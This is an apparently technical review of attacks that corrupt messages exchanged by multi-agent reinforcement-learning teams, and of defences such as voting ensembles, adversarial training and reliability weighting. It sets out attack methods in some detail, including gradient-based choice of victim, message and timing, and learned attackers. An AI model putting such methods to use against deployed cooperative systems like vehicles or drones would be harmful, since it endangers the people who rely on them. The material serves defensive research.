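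In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked groups of drones and self-driving vehicles that combined their views of a scene by sharing the intermediate outputs of neural networks instead of raw images. One malicious participant sent slightly altered values to a victim. The study concerned perception, not reinforcement learning. An attack computed on one network usually didn't work on another, because two networks that do the same task may represent information very differently. In this respect messages are harder to attack than observations, since Huang and colleagues' attacks on Atari observations often transferred between policies.

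Xue and colleagues attacked three methods in which agents learn to communicate. They picked one agent at random and trained it to add harmful content to its messages while it otherwise followed its normal policies. The attacker's reward was the team's reward with the sign reversed, minus a penalty for changing messages too much.

In one task, three predators with a limited view had to catch six prey on a 7×7 grid, and at least two predators had to attack the same prey together. The predators communicated through CommNet, an early method for learning what to send. Random noise in the messages had no obvious effect at first, but as the attacker learned, the team's return fell by 40%. In a version that penalised failed attempts to catch prey, it fell by 33%. These figures may understate the possible damage, because Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker when the return reached a preset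 level.

The effect was smaller when cars had to cross junctions without colliding. With a method called TarMAC, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% in the easy version and from 94.9% to 88.75% in the hard one. The hard version's result has a margin of error of 7.29 percentage points, so that drop may be due to chance. In StarCraft battles, teams using a third method, NDQ, also won far fewer games under attack.

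### Choosing the message, the victim and the moment

Xue and colleagues chose the attacker at random. In May 2026, Standen and colleagues published a method for choosing which messages to change, which agent to mislead and when to attack. Their attacker knows the victims' networks and alters some of the messages one agent receives.

The method uses gradients to estimate how sensitive an agent is to each message. For agent $i$ and a message from agent $j$, it adds up

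$$P_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j\to i,k}}\right|,$$

where $m_{j\to i,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the message and $L$ measures progress towards the attacker's goal. The attacker selects the messages with the largest scores and the agent whose selected messages have the largest total. It attacks only when this total exceeds a threshold, and then uses PGD to compute the false messages.

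Standen and colleagues also propose two losses that depend on which action replaces the preferred one. Their maximum loss pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Their weighted loss favours all bad actions in proportion to how bad they are, which may be easier to achieve.

They tested the attacks on teams that shared their full observations and on teams that used Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), in which agents learn to choose from four possible messages. The five tasks were grid navigation, two versions of predator-prey and two versions of the junction task. The attacker was active in about 25%, 50% or 75% of steps. The two team types, five tasks and three attack rates make 30 scenarios. The table shows the lowest mean reward that any attack in the main comparison caused at the 75% rate.

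| Task | Shared observations, no attack | Shared observations, attacked | RIAL, no attack | RIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Predator-prey, grid moves | 42.4 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Predator-prey, diagonal moves | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Small junction | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.10 |
| Large junction | −28.2 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −32.8 |

Choosing messages by their scores worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 of the 30 scenarios. Many of these were ties, so the result mainly shows that choosing by score rarely makes attacks less effective. The complete method, which includes the new losses and the choice of victim and timing, made attacks more effective in half of the scenarios. An older timing method caused the most damage in the large junction at the highest attack rate, with 22 collisions per episode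 compared with 14 to 15 for the new attacks.

At the large junction, with the middle attack rate, one earlier method changed the victim's action at every attacked step, but collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.16 per episode. The new attack with the maximum loss changed 99% of the actions and caused 18 collisions. Cars can only stop or go, so both attacks force the same kind of mistake. The difference probably comes from choosing a car and a moment where stopping or going affects whether cars collide.

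Some attacks helped the team. In navigation, attacking a quarter of the steps raised the reward of the observation-sharing team from 1.56 to as much as 2.04, and that of the RIAL team from 0.68 to as much as 1.38. A well-trained team shouldn't benefit from false messages, and Standen and colleagues acknowledge that these teams had probably learned suboptimal policies. The attacker also had full access to the networks, and none of the teams had a defence.

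RIAL's apparent robustness may be partly due to the attack budget. Its messages are pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at least 2 apart, while the attacker could move each message by at most 1. The attacker could make a message ambiguous but couldn't turn one valid message into another. Standen and colleagues suggest that a receiver could correct small changes by rounding each message to the nearest valid one, which would force the attacker to replace whole messages. Their experiments don't show how a RIAL team would cope with such replacements.

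## Defences built for corrupted messages

Defences against false messages rely on different assumptions. Voting works only if honest messages outnumber false ones. Adversarial training works best against small changes, and filtering requires the receiver to have an independent way to check a message.

### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun and colleagues' defence, the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), trains each agent to act on its own history and only $k$ of the messages it receives, chosen at random at every step. Training involves no attacker and can use any reinforcement learning algorithm. After training, the agent runs the policy on every possible group of $k$ messages to get one recommended action per group. It then takes the most frequent recommendation if actions are discrete, or the median of each coordinate if they are continuous.

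In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form $\binom{8}{2}=28$ pairs, each giving one recommendation. If an attacker corrupts two of the messages, $\binom{6}{2}=15$ pairs are clean and the other 13 contain at least one false message. At worst, the attacker can push the recommendations from all 13 above the clean ones, or all 13 below. The median of 28 ordered values lies between the 14th and the 15th, and in either case both are within the range of the clean recommendations. With three corrupted messages, only 10 pairs are clean, and the attacker can use the other 18 to move the median anywhere.

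For $N$ agents and $C$ corrupted messages, the median is safe if more than half of the groups are clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The table applies this condition to a team of nine.

| Messages per group | Number of groups | Corrupted messages tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 |

Smaller groups tolerate more corruption, but each recommendation then draws on less information. Sun and colleagues suggest using the largest groups that satisfy the condition for the expected number of corrupted messages.

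Discrete actions need a separate condition, because clean groups may recommend different actions and split their votes. In the team of nine with two corrupted messages, the attacker can influence at most 13 votes. An action with 14 or more votes must therefore have the support of at least one clean pair. In general, the winning action's votes $u_{\max}$ must satisfy

$$u_{\max}>\binom{N-1}{k}-\binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

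An agent can check this condition at every step by counting votes, but the attacker can make the check fail. If 12 clean pairs recommend turning left and three recommend turning right, the attacker can put all 13 of its votes on braking, so braking wins and the certificate doesn't apply. The attacker can do this unless at least 14 of the 15 clean pairs agree.

### What the certificate promises

When the vote condition holds, AME guarantees that at least one clean group recommended the chosen action, but that action may not be the one most clean groups recommended. If 13 clean pairs vote for left and two vote for right, an attacker with 13 votes can make right win by 15 to 13. The certificate still holds because two clean pairs recommended right.

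For continuous actions, AME guarantees that each coordinate of the action lies between the lowest and highest values that clean groups recommended. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car. If clean groups recommend 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. But if some groups recommend steering left around an obstacle and others recommend steering right, the median may be straight ahead. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed range can contain unsafe actions.

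These guarantees cover any method of attack and any size of change to a message, whereas randomised smoothing certifies only small perturbations. However, they treat an honest teammate's message as clean even if an earlier false message has misled that teammate. If false information spreads through the team, clean groups may recommend bad actions even though the certificate is still formally correct.

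AME's guarantees about the return are weaker. With discrete actions, if the vote condition holds at every step, the return under attack is at least the lowest return the $k$-message policy could obtain without an attack. This minimum is taken over every possible choice of groups and every random outcome. With 28 possible pairs at each of 200 steps, there are about $10^{289}$ sequences of groups alone. Sun and colleagues propose estimating the minimum by running the policy during training, but the lowest return in a sample can be much higher than the lowest possible return.

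With continuous actions, the attack can lower the expected return by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the return. The terms $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ limit how much rewards and transition probabilities differ between actions in the clean range. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, $V_{\max}$ is 20. If $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are both 0.1, the bound is 40, which is the whole distance between the worst and best possible returns.

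There can also be too many groups to evaluate. Nine agents with groups of two need 28 policy evaluations per decision, but 30 agents with groups of five need 118,755. The agent can evaluate a random sample of groups instead, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. With nine agents and two corrupted messages, a single random pair is clean 54% of the time. Sampling five pairs hardly helps, because a majority of the five is clean only 57% of the time.

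### When the true message loses the vote

AME assumes that honest messages overlap enough to suggest similar actions. Suppose only one of an agent's eight teammates has seen the object the agent is looking for. That teammate's message appears in seven of the 28 possible pairs of messages. If the other 21 pairs all lead to searching elsewhere, the true report is outvoted, as a single false report would be. With two informed teammates, 13 pairs contain at least one of their messages, which is still a minority. With three, 18 pairs do, which is a majority.

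Yuan and colleagues found this weakness in a task called Gold Panner. Three agents search a grid, and only one starts close enough to see the gold. It has to tell the others, because all three must load the gold at the same time. Even without an attack, teams using AME succeeded in 23% of episodes in the smaller version and none in the larger one, compared with 88% and 82% for ordinary teams. Yuan and colleagues suggest that AME often leaves out the few messages that matter. With three agents, each also receives only two messages, too few for AME's guarantee to cover even one corrupted message.

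### AME in two simulated tasks

Sun and colleagues tested AME in tasks where several messages were useful. In FoodCollector, nine agents search a plane for food of their own colour while avoiding poison. When an agent sees another agent's food, it sends that agent its own location and the distance to the food. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, who choose a distributor at random at each step. The distributors tell each other what their customers requested. Each distributor serves about 30 buyers per step, and all buyers share the same demand pattern, so the messages are largely interchangeable.

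The attacker replaced messages to one victim with any content in the valid range. Some attacks followed simple rules, such as reporting the most popular product as the least popular. Others came from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. AME used pairs of messages, which protects against two corrupted messages in both tasks when actions are continuous.

With one or two corrupted messages, AME's reward stayed close to its reward without an attack, while the reward of undefended agents fell sharply. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but AME still did better than undefended agents. As expected, larger groups raised the reward when there was no attack but made the agents less robust.

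However, voting may not account for all of AME's robustness. In FoodCollector with two corrupted messages, an AME agent that evaluated only one random pair of messages at each step, and so took no vote, still earned a much higher reward than an undefended agent. The AME agent has learned to act on little information, and it reads neither false message 54% of the time, while the undefended agent reads both at every step.

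Sun and colleagues also tested nine agents that classified handwritten digits together. Each agent saw a small patch of the image and shared what it had learned. AME still performed well when six of the eight messages contained random numbers, although this left only one clean pair out of 28. Random messages probably don't push the votes in the same direction the way a coordinated attacker would.

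In these tests, adversarial training made agents no more robust than undefended ones. Sun and colleagues trained the agents against two learned message attackers, alternating between training the agents and training the attackers. They suggest that the agents could not adapt because the team was too large, the attacked channels too uncertain and the changes too big.

The InventoryManager set-up may have made this worse. Sun and colleagues trained the agent against a fixed set of corrupted senders to save computation. They justify this by arguing that shuffling the messages prevents the agent from learning which senders to distrust, but they state elsewhere in the same appendix that they did not shuffle messages in this task. The agent could therefore have learned to ignore particular senders, which would have left it unprotected when others were corrupted.

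### Training against a population of message attackers

Yuan and colleagues got much better results from adversarial training with MA3C, which assigns one virtual attacker to each sender. The attacker sees what the sender observes and adds a separate perturbation to each of its outgoing messages. With ten agents and messages of two numbers, each attacker chooses only 18 numbers at a time. The attackers learn together to minimise the team's return, using a shared critic.

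One set of virtual attackers counts as one member of a population of 20. MA3C repeatedly updates the population as follows:

1. It selects a quarter of the members at random and trains each of them further against the current team.
2. It runs the team under each new attacker. A neural network summarises the resulting episodes as a vector, and the distance between two vectors measures how differently the team behaves under the two attackers.
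3. If a new attacker is far enough from its nearest neighbour in the population, it replaces the oldest member. Otherwise, MA3C keeps whichever of the two neighbours does more damage.

In each episode, the team then trains against a randomly chosen attacker from the population. This maximises the average return over the population, so MA3C doesn't directly solve the max-min problem, and a rare but very damaging attacker gets no more weight than any other.

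The next table shows how often teams succeeded in three of the six main test settings. In Hallway, agents in separate corridors must reach the goal at the same moment. In the StarCraft task, a scout must guide two fighters to four enemies. The attacker targeted every channel but could change the messages only by a fixed total amount.

| Training | Hallway, no attack | Hallway, attacked | StarCraft, no attack | StarCraft, attacked | Gold Panner, no attack | Gold Panner, attacked |
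|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 81% | 26% | 88% | 38% |
| Random noise | 99% | 13% | 88% | 51% | 88% | 41% |
| One learned attacker and its earlier versions | 67% | 88% | 84% | 28% | 86% | 81% |
| Population without the distance rule | 66% | 96% | 86% | 54% | 86% | 68% |
| MA3C | 97% | 98% | 86% | 67% | 87% | 81% |
| AME | 98% | 0% | 81% | 39% | 23% | 10% |

MA3C reduced performance little or not at all when there was no attack, and it gave the best or equal best result under attack in all three settings. Training on random noise helped much less. In Hallway, the noise-trained team succeeded in every episode under random noise but in only 13% of episodes under learned attackers.

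The benefit of a population is less consistent than Yuan and colleagues suggest. In Gold Panner, training against one attacker and its earlier versions worked as well as MA3C. Their results are identical in both versions of the task, including the standard deviations, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. A population without the distance rule did worse there than a single attacker. In Hallway, some methods' results varied widely between training runs. The single-attacker team averaged 67% without an attack, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so some runs must have failed almost completely.

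Yuan and colleagues tested MA3C against new attackers, but generated them with MA3C's own method. They took four attackers from each of five stages of attacker training and reported the average result. Attackers from the early stages are probably weak, so success against the strongest of the 20 may be considerably lower. The comparison also puts AME at a disadvantage, because AME doesn't claim to protect a team when every message is false. However, Yuan and colleagues report that MA3C remained more robust than AME when only some agents were under attack.

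MA3C, like every other method tested, performed worse when Yuan and colleagues raised the budget above the one used in training, but it still had the highest win rate in StarCraft. A team trained with MA3C was also a good starting point for further training at larger budgets.

### Why adversarial training failed in one study and worked in another

Sun and colleagues allowed the attacker to replace a few messages completely, while Yuan and colleagues allowed bounded changes to all of them. In FoodCollector, a message contains eight numbers between −1 and 1. The attacker can change each number by up to 2, so the false message need not contain any trace of the original. A slightly changed message still contains much of the original information, which an agent can learn to extract, for example by relying less on fine differences.

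Replacement also requires the agent to learn a different skill, which is judging which messages to trust when the attacker may corrupt any two of the eight (28 possible pairs). AME's voting rule provides this protection from the start, whereas a network trained against an attacker has to learn something similar while the attacker keeps changing.

The variety of attackers also matters, but it can't explain the whole difference. Yuan and colleagues' training against a single attacker and its earlier versions raised success under attack from 0% to 88% in Hallway and from 38% to 81% in Gold Panner, so these gains did not require a diverse population. In StarCraft, the single attacker raised the win rate only from 26% to 28%, while MA3C raised it to 67%. The size of the changes is probably the main reason the findings differ, with diversity adding protection in some tasks. The studies also differ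 in team size, task and learning algorithm, so this explanation needs a test that varies one factor at a time.

Another comparison suggests that the kind of attack matters. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, found that adversarial training did help teams of five, including in their own version of FoodCollector. Their gradient attacks made large changes to each number in a message, but maximised only the immediate effect on the victim's decision. Sun and colleagues' learned attackers planned over whole episodes, which makes them harder to withstand.

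### Reconstructing false messages

Xue and colleagues, who had trained an agent to disrupt its own team, also proposed a defence that repairs messages. An anomaly detector looks for a false message, then a second network, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original. According to Sun and colleagues, the defence handles one adversarial message and needs training data that includes the correct labels and the original messages. Developers can generate this data in a simulator, where they control the attack.

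To reduce overfitting, Xue and colleagues used policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which each side repeatedly trains against a mixture of the other side's earlier policies. MA3C uses its population for much the same purpose. PSRO gives no guarantee against an attacker outside that mixture.

Yu and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A useful message tells the receiver something it doesn't know, so if an attacker replaces the whole message, the receiver may be unable to recover the missing information. In cooperative navigation, agent 1 can correct a false message about agent 2's destination once agent 2 is clearly moving elsewhere, but by then agent 1 hardly needs the message. Messages from other teammates may help, so reconstruction is more promising when the same information reaches an agent through several channels.

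### Weighting messages by reliability

Yu and colleagues' method, Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication (ADMAC), doesn't try to recover the original message. It reduces the influence of messages that look unreliable. The agent first computes a preference for each action from its own history, then adds a preference from each message:

$$v_i=b(h_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\,g(o_i,m_{j\to i}).$$

Here $b$ and $g$ are neural networks that output one number for each action, $o_i$ is the agent's observation, and the weight $w_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the estimated reliability of the message from agent $j$. A softmax turns the total preferences $v_i$ into action probabilities.

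Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and its own history gives left a preference of 0.5. Two true messages each add 1 to left, and a false one adds 4 to right. If every message has a weight of 1, the agent goes left only 18% of the time. If the true messages have weights of 0.9 and the false one has a weight of 0.1, it goes left 87% of the time. Yu and colleagues prove that raising a message's weight makes the action that the message most strongly recommends more likely, but this guarantee doesn't limit the damage a false message can do. If the false message added 40 to right instead of 4, it would dominate the decision even with a weight of 0.1, a problem that using a median would avoid.

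ADMAC learns the weights in three stages. The agents first train without an attack. They then generate about 300,000 examples that include true messages, random messages and messages altered by a gradient attack. Finally, a classifier learns to predict which messages are reliable.

A message is labelled reliable if it gives an above-average preference to the action that the agent would most likely choose without an attack, so an altered message may be labelled reliable and a true one unreliable. This labelling makes sense if the only aim is to preserve good decisions, but it assumes that the original team makes them. If the team usually makes a particular mistake, a true message that favours a better action would be labelled unreliable.

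Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on two tasks with teams of five agents. In FoodCollector, the agents search for a fixed prey. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows only where its own treasure is and has to help others collect theirs. The attacker altered each message with a certain probability. The researchers compared ADMAC with AME, adversarial training and undefended TarMAC by measuring how long the teams took to finish.

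ADMAC performed best overall. Even without an attack, it finished the prey task sooner than TarMAC. Adversarial training made the team faster under strong attacks but slightly slower without one. AME gave some protection, but its teams were slow even when all the messages were true. Sun and colleagues had found that AME performed well in their version of FoodCollector, so team size and the amount of overlap between messages may matter as much as the task.

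AME is also poorly suited to this attack model. With five agents, each receives four messages, and AME can guarantee a safe median against only one corrupted message, using groups of one. If the attacker independently alters each message with probability 0.3, two or more of the four are corrupted in 35% of steps. ADMAC doesn't need most messages to be uncorrupted, so it can still help in those steps if the agent can use its own information to identify the corrupted ones.

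When Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC's parts separately, the reliability estimator provided most of the protection. Replacing it with a hypothetical perfect classifier improved the results further, so classification errors still reduced the team's performance somewhat. The test attacks differed from those used to train the estimator, but none came from an attacker trained over whole episodes. Such an attacker might learn to send messages that look reliable at first and then mislead the team at a critical moment.

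Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages contain unique information. An agent can reject a message claiming that the target is in a location it has already searched, but it has little basis for judging such a claim about a location it has never been near. ADMAC also applies only to discrete actions so far.

### Reducing dependence on a few channels

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based On Decentralization-oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that training often leaves a few channels carrying most of a team's communication, so the whole team may fail if those channels fail. Its method, DMAC, trains an adversary to identify and mask the most important channels. The team then trains against this adversary and learns to spread its communication more evenly.

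If an attacker replaces a report of 1.0 with 9.0, an agent that relies on that report alone moves its estimate by 8, while an agent that averages ten reports moves it by 0.8. Spreading communication across channels is therefore useful against an attacker who can corrupt the most important one. It is less clearly useful against random corruption. If each channel has a 10% chance of delivering 9.0, the agent with one channel is wrong 10% of the time and the agent with ten is wrong 65% of the time, but the average error is 0.8 in both cases. The team then benefits from spreading only if it tolerates frequent small errors better than occasional large ones.

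A team trained with masked messages may learn to manage without a message but still believe a false one. But if the training makes teammates pass on the same information through several channels, it could create the overlap that AME needs, except when only one agent has the information and has no time to share it widely.

### Comparing the assumptions

The table compares what each defence needs to work well.

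| Defence | Honest messages | Size of changes | Redundancy | Attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AME | More than half, and a larger share for groups of two or more | Any | Several teammates must support similar actions | None |
| MA3C | None need to be intact | Close to the training budget | Altered messages must keep some useful content | Learned attackers, no labels |
| Message reconstruction | All but one | Any the detector can recognise | The receiver must be able to infer the original | Labelled messages with their originals |
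| ADMAC | No fixed share | Any the estimator can recognise | The receiver's own information must expose false messages | Labelled by effect on the best action |
| DMAC | Enough unmasked channels | Removal only | Information must be available through other channels | Learned masking, no labels |

Only AME has a certificate, and it has the strictest requirement for overlapping information, so it suits sensors that measure the same quantity. MA3C is a better fit for noisy channels or slight tampering, where every message may be a little wrong. ADMAC is most useful when agents can often check messages against what they have seen. If an attacker replaces a message containing information that only its sender has, no defence in the table can restore that information.

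Combining defences may relax some of these requirements. Sun and colleagues suggest removing suspicious messages before the vote. They generated a recommended action from each message alone and measured its distance from the median. In a test with two hacked agents and six honest ones, the actions based on the hacked agents' messages were clearly further from the median. With 30 agents and three corrupted messages, AME can use groups of at most five. If a filter correctly removes one false message, AME can use groups of eight, so each recommendation draws on more information.

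However, if the filter removes an honest message instead of a corrupted one, only 35% of the groups of eight are clean, and the guarantee no longer holds. The recommendation farthest from the median may also come from a teammate with unique information, so the filter could remove the most useful message.

Standen and colleagues tested none of these defences in their May 2026 attack study. AME's guarantee also covers the kind of attacker they studied, as long as the number of corrupted messages stays within the limit, but MA3C and ADMAC have no such guarantee. An attacker with access to ADMAC's networks could compute gradients through the reliability estimator to search for harmful messages that receive a high weight.
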